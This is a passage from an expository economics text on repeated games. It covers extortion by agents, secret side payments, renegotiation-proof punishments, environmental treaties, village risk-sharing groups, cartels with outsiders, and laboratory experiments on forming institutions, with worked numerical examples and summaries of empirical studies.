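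In their model, a long-lived principal deals with a new agent in each period. The agent chooses how hard to work, the principal decides how much to pay, and the agent then sends a message that all later agents see. Later agents don't see the work or the payment. If agents report honestly, the principal pays those who work, because a bad report would end cooperation. Suppose that effort e is worth e to the principal and costs the agent e²/2, so the efficient effort is 1. Honest reports can sustain it if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2.

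If each agent can make a threat before being paid, such as "pay me or I'll report you", both effort and pay are zero at every δ. When a bad report would do enough harm to make the principal pay a hard worker, it would also do enough to make the principal pay a shirker almost as much, so every agent prefers to shirk. Cooperation then has no future value, and a bad report does the principal no harm. Barron and Guo assume that agents carry out their threats, but they find a similar breakdown if the agent and the principal bargain over the message instead.

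In both models, outsiders have to respond without knowing what happened between two people, but different information solves the problem in each. The suppliers' agreement can survive if everyone sees the payments, but seeing them usually doesn't help Barron and Guo's agents, because a record that the principal refused to pay doesn't show whether the agent had earned the payment.

Evidence about effort helps because it can make a hard worker's report more damaging than a shirker's. Suppose a public inspection finds good work with probability e/2, and later agents act on a bad report only if the inspection was favourable. If such a report would reduce the principal's payoff by 1, an agent can demand e/2 in pay. The agent's payoff is e/2 − e²/2, which is highest at e = 1/2. That is half the efficient effort, and by Barron and Guo's formula it is also the best outcome for the principal. The principal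 earns 1/4 and the agent 1/8. The agent has to earn something because even a little work gives it some power to extort. This arrangement needs a δ of at least 4/5, since the principal must have enough future profit to lose.

A lasting relationship between the principal and each agent can also help. Barron and Guo show that if staying on good terms is worth d to each of them, patient players can sustain effort that costs up to 3d. The players can use good terms to punish an agent who shirks, punish a principal who doesn't pay a hard worker, and reward a principal who refuses to pay a shirker. The reward deals with extortion. If d is small, agents still do little work.

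### What outsiders can do to a group that leaves

The firm and one supplier can secure 10 because the excluded supplier can't affect their payoff. In the labour market, too, a firm that leaves with some workers keeps everything they produce together. But in the examples of the four regions and the three firms, a group's payoff depends on the outsiders. Ali and Liu don't discuss these two examples, but their theorem on secret payments applies to them directly.

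Outsiders hurt a group of s regions most by stopping their own cleanup. The group still does best when each member cleans up s units, so each member earns s²/2 and the group secures s³/2 in total. Firms that leave the cartel secure nothing, because the outsiders can flood the market.

| Group | Total it can secure | Total it gets by staying |
|---|---|---|
| One region | 0.5 | 8 |
| Two regions | 4 | 16 |
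| Three regions | 13.5 | 24 |
| One firm in the cartel | 0 | 12 |
| Two firms in the cartel | 0 | 24 |
| The buyer and one supplier | 10 | 7 |

Only the buyer and supplier can secure more than they get by staying, so equal cooperation among the regions and the equal cartel can both survive secret payments if the players are patient enough. The table has no row for the grand coalition because there are no outsiders to hide payments from.

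These are the requirements of the beta core when members can pay each other. A group's total payoff must be at least what it can get by responding to the outsiders' most harmful action. A group that makes secret payments one period at a time is therefore about as hard to deter as one that can commit to a joint plan forever and share the proceeds. If outsiders can't affect a group's payoff, the beta core is the ordinary core, which is why only core outcomes can be sustained when wages are private.

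Secret payments limit how unequal the regions' shares can be. Without them, one region could take almost 30.5 of the total 32, leaving the others barely more than 0.5 each. With secret payments, the other three must get more than 13.5 in total, so one region must get less than 18.5. Secret payments don't limit the firms' shares in this way, because a pair of firms can secure no more than a single firm can.

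The theorem doesn't specify how patient the players must be, but we can check the one-year punishments from the last section, in which the scapegoat region lost 6. If payments within a group are hidden, the punishment can't be aimed at the member who gained least, and the others can compensate whoever is punished. The punishment must therefore make the group as a whole lose.

When regions can pay each other, two that defect together gain 4 between them and lose 6 a year later, so deterring them takes a δ of at least 2/3, up from 1/3 without payments. For three regions the threshold rises from 1/12 to 1/4. In the punishment year, the hardest group to deter, other than the scapegoat alone, is the scapegoat with one partner. They could gain 2 in total, so deterring them takes a δ of at least 1/3. If all four block, everyone sees the payments, so the plan can punish the one who gained least.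 A lone region, which gains 4.5, is still the hardest to deter, so the plan works when δ is at least 3/4, as before.

The cartel has to be more patient when its members can pay each other. While the scapegoat produces nothing, the other two could earn 36 instead of 32 by cutting their output together. If they did, one of them would be the next scapegoat and lose 12, but the other would earn 16 instead of 12 while punishing it, so the pair would lose only 8. Deterring them takes a δ of at least 1/2, whereas a δ of 1/3 was enough for the whole plan without payments.

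Flooding the market also requires spare capacity. If each firm could produce only 2 units, its share of the cartel's output, no firm could cheat or punish a cheat. Suppose instead that each firm can produce 2.5 units. If the other two produce at full capacity, a lone firm's best reply is to do the same, and it earns 2.5 × (12 − 7.5) = 11.25, less than the 12 it gets in the cartel. Two firms facing a third at full capacity can earn at most about 22.6 between them, less than the 24 they get in the cartel. The same is true at any capacity above 2, so whenever firms have enough capacity to cheat, they also have enough to make leaving the cartel unprofitable.

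## Punishments that the players may agree to cancel

The harsher of the two one-year punishments for the four regions also hurts the three innocent ones, which earn 6.5 that year instead of 8. If the four meet after one has cheated but before the punishment starts, they would all do better to cancel it and go on cleaning up 4 units each. A region that expects this has no punishment to fear, so the plan does not deter cheating, even though it seemed to work at a δ of 1/2.

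Ali and Liu's test doesn't detect the problem, because the plan would name a new scapegoat if all four skipped the punishment. Regions that renegotiate also agree that nobody will be punished for forgiving. Ali and Liu's test lets any coalition block for one period, while renegotiation can change the whole future but requires everyone to agree.

### The weak test and the strong test

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it prescribes after one history is strictly better for every player than the future it prescribes after another. If the players would believe in a better future after one history, they have no reason to settle for a worse one after another, because the past doesn't change what they can do. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently reached the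 same definition and called it internal consistency.

The grim trigger fails because all four regions prefer 8 a year to 3.5. The harsher scapegoat plan also fails. The milder one, in which the three innocent regions clean up 2 units each, passes because they earn 8 whether they punish or forgive. They can break this tie by cleaning up 2.25 units each, which earns them about 8.22, so they would lose by forgiving. The scapegoat then loses 5.25 instead of 6, so δ must be at least 6/7, up from 3/4, to deter a lone defector.

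Farrell and Maskin work out which payoffs two patient players can sustain. For each player, there must be a pair of actions that holds that player below its normal payoff, even if it responds as well as it can, and gives the other player at least the punisher's own normal payoff, so that the punisher has no wish to stop. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof that these conditions are sufficient and repaired the proof by making the conditions slightly stricter.

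The requirement limits how unevenly two firms can split a cartel's profit. In the running example, two firms can earn 36 between them. Without renegotiation, patient firms can sustain any split that gives both of them something, even 35 and 1. But to hold the weaker firm to 1, the stronger one would have to produce 10 units and would earn only 20 instead of 35, so it would rather cancel the punishment. At a split of 32 and 4, the stronger firm can punish by producing 8 units while the weaker one produces nothing. The stronger firm still earns 32, and the weaker firm could earn at most 4 by ignoring the punishment. Any more unequal split fails, so each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit. Firms that compete on price need almost a third each, because a price low enough to hurt a rival leaves little profit for the firm that sets it.

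At one extreme is the prisoners' dilemma, where the test rules out nothing for patient players, because a player who cheats can make amends by cooperating while the other defects, which benefits the punisher. At the other is a version of stone-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing. There, the punisher can never earn more than the other player could by responding well, so no punishment is possible and the players can't improve on what they get in a single round.

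The weak test compares a plan's possible futures only with one another. Three firms that compete forever and earn 9 each pass it, because their future is the same after every history. Farrell and Maskin's strong test also rejects a plan if some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan would give every player more than they get in one of the original plan's futures. The competing firms fail the strong test, since a cartel with a scapegoat passes the weak test and pays each firm 12.

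The cartel's own punishment, in which two firms produce 4 units each and the scapegoat nothing, passes the weak test because the punishers earn 16 instead of 12. But it fails the strong test. The three firms together earn only 32 that period, so patient firms could all do better by switching to a full cartel with slightly unequal shares. The plan passes the strong test if the punishers produce 3 units each. They then earn 18 each, the industry still earns 36, and no other plan can make all three firms better off. This version requires more patience, because a scapegoat could now earn 9 by ignoring the punishment. Deterring that takes a δ of at least 3/4, up from 1/3.

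Some games have no plan that passes the strong test, such as price competition between two patient firms. Farrell and Maskin admit that the test may be too strict, since a plan can fail it for being worse than another plan that isn't itself credible.

### Treaties whose members might forgive

For treaties on shared resources, the question is how many countries can take part before they would rather forgive a violation than punish it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) modeled this as a repeated game with a renegotiation-proof treaty, alongside the one-shot model described earlier, and found in both that treaties can achieve little. Barrett (1998) gives a simpler version in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, later published as *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999).

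Each of N identical countries either cooperates or defects. If z countries cooperate, each defector earns bz and each cooperator earns dz − c, where c > d ≥ b > 0. A country always earns more by defecting, but their total payoff is highest when everyone cooperates. Under the punishment rule, called Getting-Even, a country that breaches the agreement cooperates for one period while everyone else defects, and then they all cooperate again.

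While they punish, the other countries each earn b from the offender's lone effort. If they forgave, each would earn dN − c. They carry out the punishment only if b is at least dN − c, which means

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

So a treaty can include every country only if each one gains no more from full cooperation than a defector gains from one other country's effort. Barrett concludes that the international system can sustain worldwide cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

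If b and d are 3 and c is 4, the limit is two countries. Three would earn 5 each by cooperating and only 3 by punishing, so they would forgive a cheater. If b and d are 1 and c is 149, the limit is 150, but each of the 150 countries gains just 1. Barrett assumes that countries hardly discount the future, and the second case depends heavily on this assumption. A country that cheats earns 149 for a period instead of 1, and then −148 instead of 1, so it is deterred only if δ is at least 148/149, compared with 1/3 in the two-country case.

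Barrett also considers having fewer countries punish, but rejects the idea because the innocent countries that kept cooperating would lose by the punishment and want to cancel it. That conclusion depends on requiring every innocent country to be content with the punishment. Under the weak test, a plan fails only if *everyone* would gain by cancelling, so it passes if even one punisher would not.

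Suppose five countries have the first set of payoffs and, for each possible offender, name one other country to punish it by defecting for one period. Each country earns 11 under full cooperation. A country that cheats earns 12, then 8 while it is being punished. The punisher earns 12 in that period, so it won't agree to cancel the punishment. Cheating gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next period, so a δ of 1/3 is enough to deter it. The same arithmetic works for any number of countries.

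The weakness is that the other three countries' payoffs also drop from 11 to 8. They could pay the punisher a little more than 1 to forgive and still come out ahead. Barrett shows that the old limit returns if the innocent countries can compensate each other and choose the response that is best for them jointly. The number of countries that can cooperate therefore depends heavily on whether those that want to forgive can compensate those that don't.

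Splitting a treaty in two works for a similar reason. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) divides identical countries into two regions, and each country decides whether to sign its own region's agreement. Each unit of clean-up is worth the same however much has already been done. The game repeats forever, and the agreements must pass the weak test. Hagen and Eisenack (2014) report that two coexisting agreements can have more signatories than a single one.

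Barrett's payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose four countries form two pairs, each with its own treaty. Each country earns 8 when all cooperate. If one country cheats, only its partner punishes it. The partner earns 9 while punishing, since three countries are still cooperating, so it has no reason to stop. The offender gains 1 and then loses 3, so a δ of 1/3 is again enough. A single treaty that called on all the others to punish could hold only two countries. But with two treaties, each country in the other pair loses 3 during the punishment, so this arrangement is also open to bribes.

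Regions that can choose how much to clean up can also punish by shifting the work. Suppose n regions cooperate fully, so that each cleans up n units and earns n²/2. After a breach, the scapegoat still does n units, and each of the others does z. The threat works only if the scapegoat can't earn n²/2 by doing less, which requires z to be below (n + 1)/2. The others will carry it out willingly only if they earn at least n²/2 themselves. With four regions, both conditions hold if z is at least 2 but below 2.5. With five, no level works, because the first condition requires z to be below 3 and the second requires at least 3.

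The limit of four no longer applies if the scapegoat can be made to do more than its usual share. Eight regions normally clean up 8 units each and earn 32 each. Suppose that after a breach the scapegoat cleans up 12 units and the others 4 each. The others still earn 32. The scapegoat earns −32, but would earn 28.5 if it refused and cleaned up only 1 unit. Refusing raises its payoff by 60.5 this year and lowers it by 64 next year, so it accepts if δ is at least about 0.95. In the one-shot treaty game, only three of the eight regions signed. In practice, a government might not accept a year with such a large loss.

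Barrett uses the models to comment on a dispute about why countries comply with treaties. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that countries comply because international norms require it, and that treaties rarely need sanctions. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that compliance is high because most treaties require little. Barrett assumes that every signatory complies, so countries decide only whether to sign. When b equals d, the largest treaty that can include everyone is the same size as before. The worst a signatory can do by cheating is what it would do if it left, so a threat that keeps countries in the treaty also makes them comply. On this account, the difficulty is deterring countries from staying out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricts trade with countries that haven't joined, while the Kyoto Protocol on climate change has no such mechanism.

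### When only some of the players renegotiate

In these models every country takes part in the talks, but in Miller and Watson's model a fixed group of insiders negotiates without the others. The insiders' agreement works only because everyone expects play to follow it. In each period the insiders may get a chance to meet. Then players can make payments, choose their actions, and pay again after seeing what everyone did. Insiders drop a plan if they could all gain by switching to another whose later stages they were already prepared to carry out.

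If the insiders meet only once, at the start, they can threaten each outsider with its worst equilibrium and take everything above the payoff it would get there. They lose most of this power if they keep meeting. Miller and Watson prove that after each meeting, the outsiders face the same future whatever they did before it.

Giving an outsider the reward promised for last year's effort would leave the insiders worse off this year, so they would agree to drop it at their next meeting. If punishing the outsider benefits the insiders, they will do it even if the outsider behaved well, and if it harms them, they will cancel it, so the outsider's behaviour doesn't affect whether it is punished.

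The first version of the proof lets insiders extort money from outsiders by demanding payment before anyone acts. The second rules this out and assumes that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and that the temptation to cheat grows at least in proportion to the effort required. If outsiders faced different futures after two histories, the plan would have to prescribe different efforts. The insiders could prescribe the average of the two, which would cost less for the same benefit and be no harder to enforce. They would all gain, so they would have replaced the original plan when they met.

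The remaining option is payment within the period. Suppose three of the four regions are insiders who meet every year. Without payments, they do 3 units each and earn 5.5, while the fourth does 1 unit and earns 9.5. Now suppose they offer the fourth region money at the end of the year if it cleans up z units. Doing z units instead of 1 leaves it (z − 1)²/2 worse off before payment, so they must pay at least that. Each extra unit is worth 3 to the three insiders together, so they buy more until the next unit would also cost them 3, at z = 4. They pay 4.5. Total clean-up rises from 10 to 13, each insider earns 7, and the outsider still earns 9.5.

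The outsider now works harder than the insiders, as Miller and Watson find in general for otherwise identical players. The insiders choose their own effort by counting only the benefit to themselves. When they pay the outsider to make an effort, they need to cover only part of the cost, because the outsider also benefits from clean air. Miller and Watson suggest carbon offsets and payments for environmental services as examples.

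Someone has to make sure the insiders pay once the work is done, and they can do this for each other. Their total is the same after every meeting, but its division can change, so an insider that withholds its payment can get a smaller share later. If the three have equal bargaining power, Miller and Watson's formulas imply that the arrangement above needs a δ of at least 7/9. Less patient insiders would have to accept less effort from everyone.

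Miller and Watson also conclude that insiders earn more than outsiders, but this depends on how patient the players are. In their example of three identical nations, two of them insiders, their formulas give the insiders more than the outsider only if δ is below 4/7. Once δ reaches 3/4, the insiders earn 2 each and the outsider earns 2.25, because it free-rides on their effort and they have to pay it for anything beyond what it would do by itself. In the four-region case, the outsider earns 9.5 but would get only an equal share of 8 by joining. Miller and Watson leave who joins to later work.

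The insiders' promises hold until their next meeting. If they meet less often, they can reward or punish an outsider in later years as well, and this incentive is stronger the rarer the meetings are.

### Mutual insurance and members who leave together

In the models above, either everyone or a fixed set of insiders can rewrite the plan. Farrell and Maskin doubted whether their test suits games with three or more players, since any smaller group might also renegotiate. In mutual insurance, for example, villagers who share their harvests rely on those with lucky harvests to stay, but several lucky villagers can leave together and insure each other from then on.

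Suppose that each villager harvests either 1 or nothing each year, with equal chances and independently of the others. Eating an amount c is worth 2c − c², so a little food matters more to someone who has none. A villager alone gets 1/2 a year on average. If n villagers pool their harvests and share equally, each gets

3/4 − 1/(4n).

This is 0.625 for two villagers, 0.7 for five and 0.7375 for twenty. Each extra member adds less than the one before.

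If villagers could leave only individually, the group could be any size. The temptation to leave is greatest when only one person has a harvest, and a δ of 0.8 is enough to keep that person in, because anyone who leaves must live without insurance from then on.

Stopping people from leaving together is much harder. Suppose k of the n villagers have harvests and leave as a group, eating their own food this year and insuring each other afterwards. They gain by this if k(n − k)/n is more than δ/(4(1 − δ)). The left side is largest when half the village has a harvest, so the village can keep that half from leaving only if it has at most about δ/(1 − δ) members. With δ = 0.9, the limit is nine. If ten villagers try to share and five have a good year, those five leave, and their group is small enough to prevent the same kind of walkout.

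The limit is lower if those who leave can take some of the unlucky with them. Suppose six villagers share and three have harvests, so each person eats 0.5. If five shut out one neighbour who has nothing, each of the five eats 0.6. With δ = 0.9, that is worth more than the slightly better insurance a sixth member would provide in later years, so five is the largest group that lasts. Patience raises the limit but doesn't remove it, because the benefit of one more member shrinks as the group grows.

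A group is harder to sustain when its members are more confident that those who leave together will stay together. Suppose that people who leave together expect to stay together with probability p, and otherwise to end up alone. With δ = 0.9, twenty villagers can share equally if p is 0.85, but not if it is 0.9. So although the twenty needed some trust to begin sharing, more trust can break up a village-wide arrangement into groups of five, whose members get 0.7 a year instead of 0.7375.

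### The same plans under different tests

Even simple plans can pass some tests and fail others. For the four regions with a δ of 0.9, the table shows whether each plan survives lone defectors, groups that can block for one year, and an agreement by all four to switch to a better part of the same plan (the weak test).

| Plan | Lone defectors | Blocking groups | Agreement to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
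| Grim trigger | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| One-year scapegoat, others do 1 unit | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| One-year scapegoat, others do 2 units | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Everyone does 1 unit forever | Survives | Fails | Survives |

The players would not agree to cancel the last plan, but only because it contains nothing better to switch to. It fails the strong test because the third plan also passes the weak test and gives everyone a payoff of 8. It also fails when groups can block, because it is the grim trigger's punishment, which any pair would abandon.

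Barrett considered requiring treaties to withstand deviations by smaller groups as well, using Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston's idea of coalition-proofness, but noted that it raises technical problems in infinitely repeated games. The third plan survives every test in the table, but it still assumes that all four regions take part in the negotiations. If three of them negotiate every year without the fourth, the fourth's future no longer depends on what it does, so the threat of becoming the scapegoat has no effect on it and the others have to pay it instead.

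The tests give different results for the second plan because they make different assumptions about what happens to the old rules once everyone has agreed to ignore them. Farrell and Maskin assume that the old rules lapse. They contrast this with work by Geir Asheim from 1989, in which any player can later insist on going back to them. Under Asheim's assumption, two players who agree to forgive a breach take a risk, because one of them can cheat during the supposed reconciliation and then demand that the old rules apply. Under those rules, both players have failed to carry out the punishment, and a joint failure goes unpunished, so the cheat escapes. A player who foresees this may prefer the original punishment. Ali and Liu's test is closer to Asheim's assumption, since the plan stays in force after a breach by all the players.

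## Evidence from cartels, villages and laboratory experiments

Economists have compared some of these predictions with cartel records, surveys of farming villages and laboratory games played for money. Most of this work examines how large groups become and who stays outside them. Punishment is harder to study in the field because threats that work don't have to be carried out.

### Cartels that leave firms outside

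When spillovers are positive, the theory predicts that some players will stay out and free-ride. Real cartels often have outsiders. *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010) cites two older counts. Hay and Kelly examined 65 American cartel cases from 1963 to 1972 and reported market shares for 45, of which about two thirds did not include every firm. Griffin studied 54 well-known international cartels, and 53 were incomplete. Both counts cover only cartels that were discovered, which may differ from those that were not.

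European Commission decisions from 2000 to 2004 document cartels that did not include every producer. The members of a citric acid cartel made 60 percent of the world's output when they formed it, and Chinese suppliers stayed outside. An industrial tubes cartel lasted 13 years, and its members accounted for 75 to 85 percent of production, although at least two significant producers never joined.

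Mergers of less than 80 percent of the industry lost money in the Cournot model, but Bos and Harrington's model shows how a smaller cartel can be profitable. Firms sell the same product and compete on price in every period, but each has a fixed capacity. Without a cartel, the price falls to cost and firms make no profit. If a cartel sets a higher price, each outsider charges slightly less and sells all it can make. The members share the remaining customers in proportion to their capacities.

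The grim trigger holds the cartel together. A member that undercuts the others can sell its full capacity for one period, but the price then falls to cost forever. Let D be the amount buyers want at the cartel's price, O the outsiders' total capacity and C the cartel's. A loyal member sells the fraction (D − O)/C of its capacity in every period, so cheating doesn't pay if

(D − O)/C ≥ 1 − δ.

A firm's own size doesn't appear in this condition, so large and small members need the same patience.

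A firm's size affects whether it joins a cartel. Bos and Harrington apply the stability test of d'Aspremont and colleagues. A firm that joins raises the price but must stop selling at full capacity. A very small firm barely affects the price, so it stays out. Bos and Harrington prove that if joining is profitable for one firm, it is also profitable for any larger firm, and that a stable cartel of the largest firms always exists when firms are patient enough. Existing members always welcome another firm.

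One example has eight firms. Buyers want 100 units when the price equals cost, and one unit less for each cent above cost. Two firms can make 40 units each, three can make 20 each and three can make 10 each. The stable cartel consists of the two largest firms. The outsiders supply 90 units, so the cartel maximizes its profit by charging 5 cents above cost and selling the remaining 5 units. Each member earns 12.5 cents per period, while an outsider with half a member's capacity earns $1.

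Neither member leaves, because the other couldn't raise the price alone and both would earn nothing. A 20-unit outsider doesn't join either, because the cartel would then charge 15 cents above cost and sell only 15 units. The newcomer would sell 3 of those units and earn 45 cents instead of $1. The cartel has only 47 percent of the industry's capacity, but it makes a profit because the outsiders already produce all they can. Its members must be very patient, because at the two-member cartel's price each sells only a sixteenth of its capacity, so δ must be at least 15/16.

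If two of the 20-unit firms merge, the merged firm would earn $2 outside the cartel. If it joins, the cartel charges 25 cents above cost and each of the three members earns about $2.08, so it joins and the margin over cost rises fivefold. Bos and Harrington conclude that mergers between medium-sized firms may raise prices the most. They also simulated 100,000 random markets for each number of firms from five to ten. Such mergers had the largest or nearly the largest average effect on prices in markets with eight or more firms, but in markets with five, the merger of the two smallest firms did.

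As in the model, the cartels formed without every firm in the industry, but the cases don't always show why a firm was outside. The Swedish firm Powerpipe, a sizable competitor, chose not to join the Danish cartel in district heating pipes, as a free-rider would. The Chinese vitamin suppliers may have had no such choice. Bos and Harrington suggest that the European, Japanese and Korean members of the vitamin cartels may have excluded the Chinese firms because they didn't know them well enough to trust them.

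The vitamin B1 cartel also shows a limit of assuming that capacities are fixed. In its first three years, Chinese firms increased their supply and the cartel's share of the world market fell from 70 to 52 percent.

These cases can't test the prediction that free-riders are the players who moved first, because that prediction concerns identical firms and real firms differ in size. Firms are identical in Marc Escrihuela-Villar's models of repeated competition, which Bos and Harrington discuss. In these models, firms have a reason to form only the smallest cartel that can sustain itself, because a member that left would end the collusion for everyone.

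### Cheating and retaliation

Repeated-game models usually assume that firms can see who cheated and will punish them severely. The records of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners, suggest that real firms work hard to detect cheating and then punish it only mildly.

In *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, David Genesove and Wallace Mullin report that the institute enforced a code of ethics that made price cuts easier to detect, but never fixed prices or set output quotas or market shares. In *Rules, communication, and collusion* (2001), they explain that refiners adopted uniform business practices so that a firm couldn't hide a discount in unusual terms. At their meetings, the refiners interpreted the rules, decided whether a firm had cheated, and kept others from mistaking innocent actions for cheating.

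Some refiners cheated, and the others retaliated only mildly. Neither fact fits the simplest theory, the grim trigger with perfect information. Mild retaliation is closer to what renegotiation predicts, since firms that meet regularly can agree to call off a costly price war. But Genesove and Mullin attribute the restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents, and evidence from one cartel isn't enough to separate these explanations.

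Cartels also end more often than in the simplest theory, where a stable cartel of patient firms lasts forever if conditions don't change. According to Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's 2006 survey, average durations in different studies range from 3.7 to 10 years. Some cartels last less than a year, and others for decades. Durations alone don't show whether a cartel ended because a member cheated, outsiders grew or the authorities found it.

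### Insurance in Indian villages

In the earlier example of mutual insurance, joint departures limited the size of a sharing group, but lone departures did not. *Risk-Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (Bold and Broer, 2015) compares both versions with survey data on 102 households in three Indian villages from 1976 to 1981. When a household's income changed by 1 percent, its consumption changed by about 0.2 percent on average, so households were well insured, though not fully.

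The survey doesn't record who shared with whom, so Bold and Broer distinguish large groups from small ones by how consumption should respond to income. In a large group, only households with good harvests are tempted to leave, and the group keeps them by letting them consume more. Each of the other households gives up only a little, so a household's consumption jumps when its income rises but hardly reacts when its income falls. In a group of two, any increase in one household's share reduces the other's by the same amount, so consumption responds equally to rises and falls in income. In Bold and Broer's simulations, the gap between the two responses grows quickly once a group has more than about three households.

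They chose the patience and risk aversion values that made each version best fit the overall amount of insurance. The last row of the table shows how much consumption growth varied when income rose, divided by how much it varied when income fell or stayed the same.

| | Survey data | Households can leave only alone | Households can leave together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in a sharing group | Not observed | 31 to 37 | 4 |
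| Change in consumption when income changes by 1 percent | 0.17 to 0.22 percent | 0.26 to 0.31 percent | 0.23 percent |
| Variation when income rises relative to other times | 0.60 to 0.75 | 35 to 39 | About 1 |

The version with lone departures predicts a huge asymmetry that the villages didn't have. When Bold and Broer fitted it to the last row as well, it came closer only by predicting perfect insurance, which the villages also lacked. The version with joint departures fits both features much better.

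This is good evidence against a single sharing group in which households can leave only alone, but weaker evidence for groups of four. The predicted size depends on how much people dislike risk. At the values commonly used in earlier studies, the model with joint departures predicts groups of two, and consumption in those groups would react to income at least twice as much as it did in the survey. To get groups of four, Bold and Broer need a risk-aversion coefficient between 4 and 7, while most estimates are around 1. They reply that the implied caution is in line with measurements from poorer countries. They also had to simplify the model to solve it for whole villages, for example by assuming that households that leave together usually treat each other equally.

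If group size responds to the need for insurance, public insurance could break up private groups. In *Economic risk sharing revisited*, a VoxEU summary of their research, Bold and Broer calculate that a 10 percent redistributive tax lowers the predicted group size in Kanzara, one of the three villages, from four households to three. This undoes some of the smoothing the tax was meant to provide.

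### Brothers in Malawi and funeral societies in Ethiopia

In *Group Size and the Efficiency of Informal Risk Sharing*, Fitzsimons, Malde and Vera-Hernández (2015) use family size as a measure of how many people could share risk. They studied 524 households in the Mchinji district of Malawi, where most people grow their own food and few have formal insurance. By custom among the Chewa, the main ethnic group there, a woman's brothers help look after her household. Surveyors visited each household twice, about a year apart, and recorded its consumption and any crop losses.

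Fitzsimons and colleagues found that households were less well insured when the wife had many brothers. After a crop loss, households where she had three or more brothers cut their consumption by roughly a quarter relative to those where she had one or two. Households where she had fewer brothers showed no clear fall. If households could leave a sharing arrangement only one at a time, more brothers should instead mean better insurance. The number of the wife's sisters made no difference, so the result probably isn't due to large families being poorer.

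Joint departures could explain this. Several brothers with good harvests can insure each other and leave out the rest of the family, while one or two brothers have fewer partners to leave with. When Fitzsimons and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the data, it produced a similar pattern. However, the same theory can also predict better insurance in larger families, depending on which group sizes are stable, so the data are stronger evidence against the simple model with lone departures than for this one. The researchers also couldn't observe the brothers' own harvests, and their simulations suggest that this makes the harm from larger groups look smaller than it is.

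Funeral societies are easier to observe because they have rules and members. Bold and Dercon (2009), in *Contract Design in Insurance Groups*, studied them in six Ethiopian villages. Some societies collect money only when somebody dies, while others build up savings from regular premiums. Bold and Dercon model both as arrangements that must be stable against members leaving together. They calculate that savings make an arrangement harder to enforce, so less cohesive groups prefer not to save.

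### Forming an institution in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and see who joins. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people would join an organisation that forces its members to contribute to a public good. Subjects played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, they first said whether they were willing to join. The willing subjects then voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Finally, everyone decided how much to contribute. The organisation punished any member who did not contribute everything, while outsiders could free-ride.

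In a later version by Detemple and Kosfeld, each subject has 10 units of money. Each unit a subject contributes becomes 2.4 units, which the whole group shares equally, and members pay 1 unit each to set up the institution. If outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs depend only on the share of the group that commits.

| Share of the group that commits | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
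|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 10 |
| Half | 11 | 22 |
| Three quarters | 17 | 28 |
| Everyone | 23 | – |

If subjects care only about money, the standard prediction is that exactly half will commit. When half are willing, none of them gains by withdrawing, because the others would then vote the institution down and everyone would earn 10. A larger group can lose a member and still go ahead, so in a group of four, a subject who withdraws from full membership earns 28 instead of 23. The same reasoning limits a clean-air treaty to three regions, except that here willing members can refuse to go ahead, so the smallest worthwhile group needs every one of its members.

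In Kosfeld and colleagues' two treatments, this reasoning predicted that only 50 or 67 percent of players would take part, but about 75 percent of the organisations that formed included all four players. By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 percent of groups had an organisation. Players often voted against an organisation that would have let somebody free-ride, even when it would have paid them more than having none. Kosfeld and colleagues show that people who dislike earning less than others would behave this way. In the table, an outsider earns 11 more than a member, whatever the size of the group.

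Full membership could also arise without a concern for fairness. Suppose that subjects with the payoffs in the table committed permanently, one group at a time, as in Ray and Vohra's bargaining game. A subject who stayed out first would expect others to do the same until only half were left, and that half would then commit. Staying out would therefore earn the first subject 22, less than the 23 from full membership, so they would propose that everyone join. This argument doesn't depend on the number of players. But it doesn't explain why subjects rejected profitable institutions with outsiders, whereas a dislike of unequal payoffs does.

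### Larger groups

In 2025, Detemple and Kosfeld, in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They kept the payoffs in the table the same for each size, so that any difference would come from the number of people. Both theories again predict a working institution, one with half of the group as members and the other with the whole group. But institutions almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve.

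When all the subjects were willing to commit, large groups approved the institution about as often as small ones, but at least one subject in a large group was almost always unwilling. Most subjects would accept an institution that left out only one or two people, but a small minority strongly objected. The minority's share was the same at every group size, but a larger group was more likely to include an objector, and one objector could veto the institution. For example, if each willing subject had a 10 percent chance of objecting, three willing subjects would all agree 73 percent of the time, seven 48 percent of the time, and eleven 31 percent of the time.

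Failed votes could in principle have taught the hold-outs that nobody would cooperate without them, but Detemple and Kosfeld found that this happened less in larger groups. With the payoffs in the table, the temptation to hold out is also greater in larger groups, since a subject who withdraws from full membership while the others go ahead gains 5 in a group of four, 8 in a group of eight and 9 in a group of twelve.

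A rule that requires everyone's consent therefore has a drawback missing from the theory of membership. In the models, a veto protects a group from free-riders because all the players know what the others will accept. If some players have unusual preferences, the veto can prevent any agreement. With eight or twelve subjects, the result resembles the pessimistic conclusion about treaties, but for a different reason. In theory, a small institution forms that its members find worthwhile, but the subjects usually formed none.

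Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, came closer to confirming the theory of treaties. In their experiment, few players joined when members had to contribute the amount that was best for all the members together. A less demanding agreement did not attract more members, although in theory it should, because each gives up less by joining. Players did better when the members set the terms themselves, with each able to suggest a minimum contribution and the lowest suggestion binding on all of them.

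### Handing power to another player

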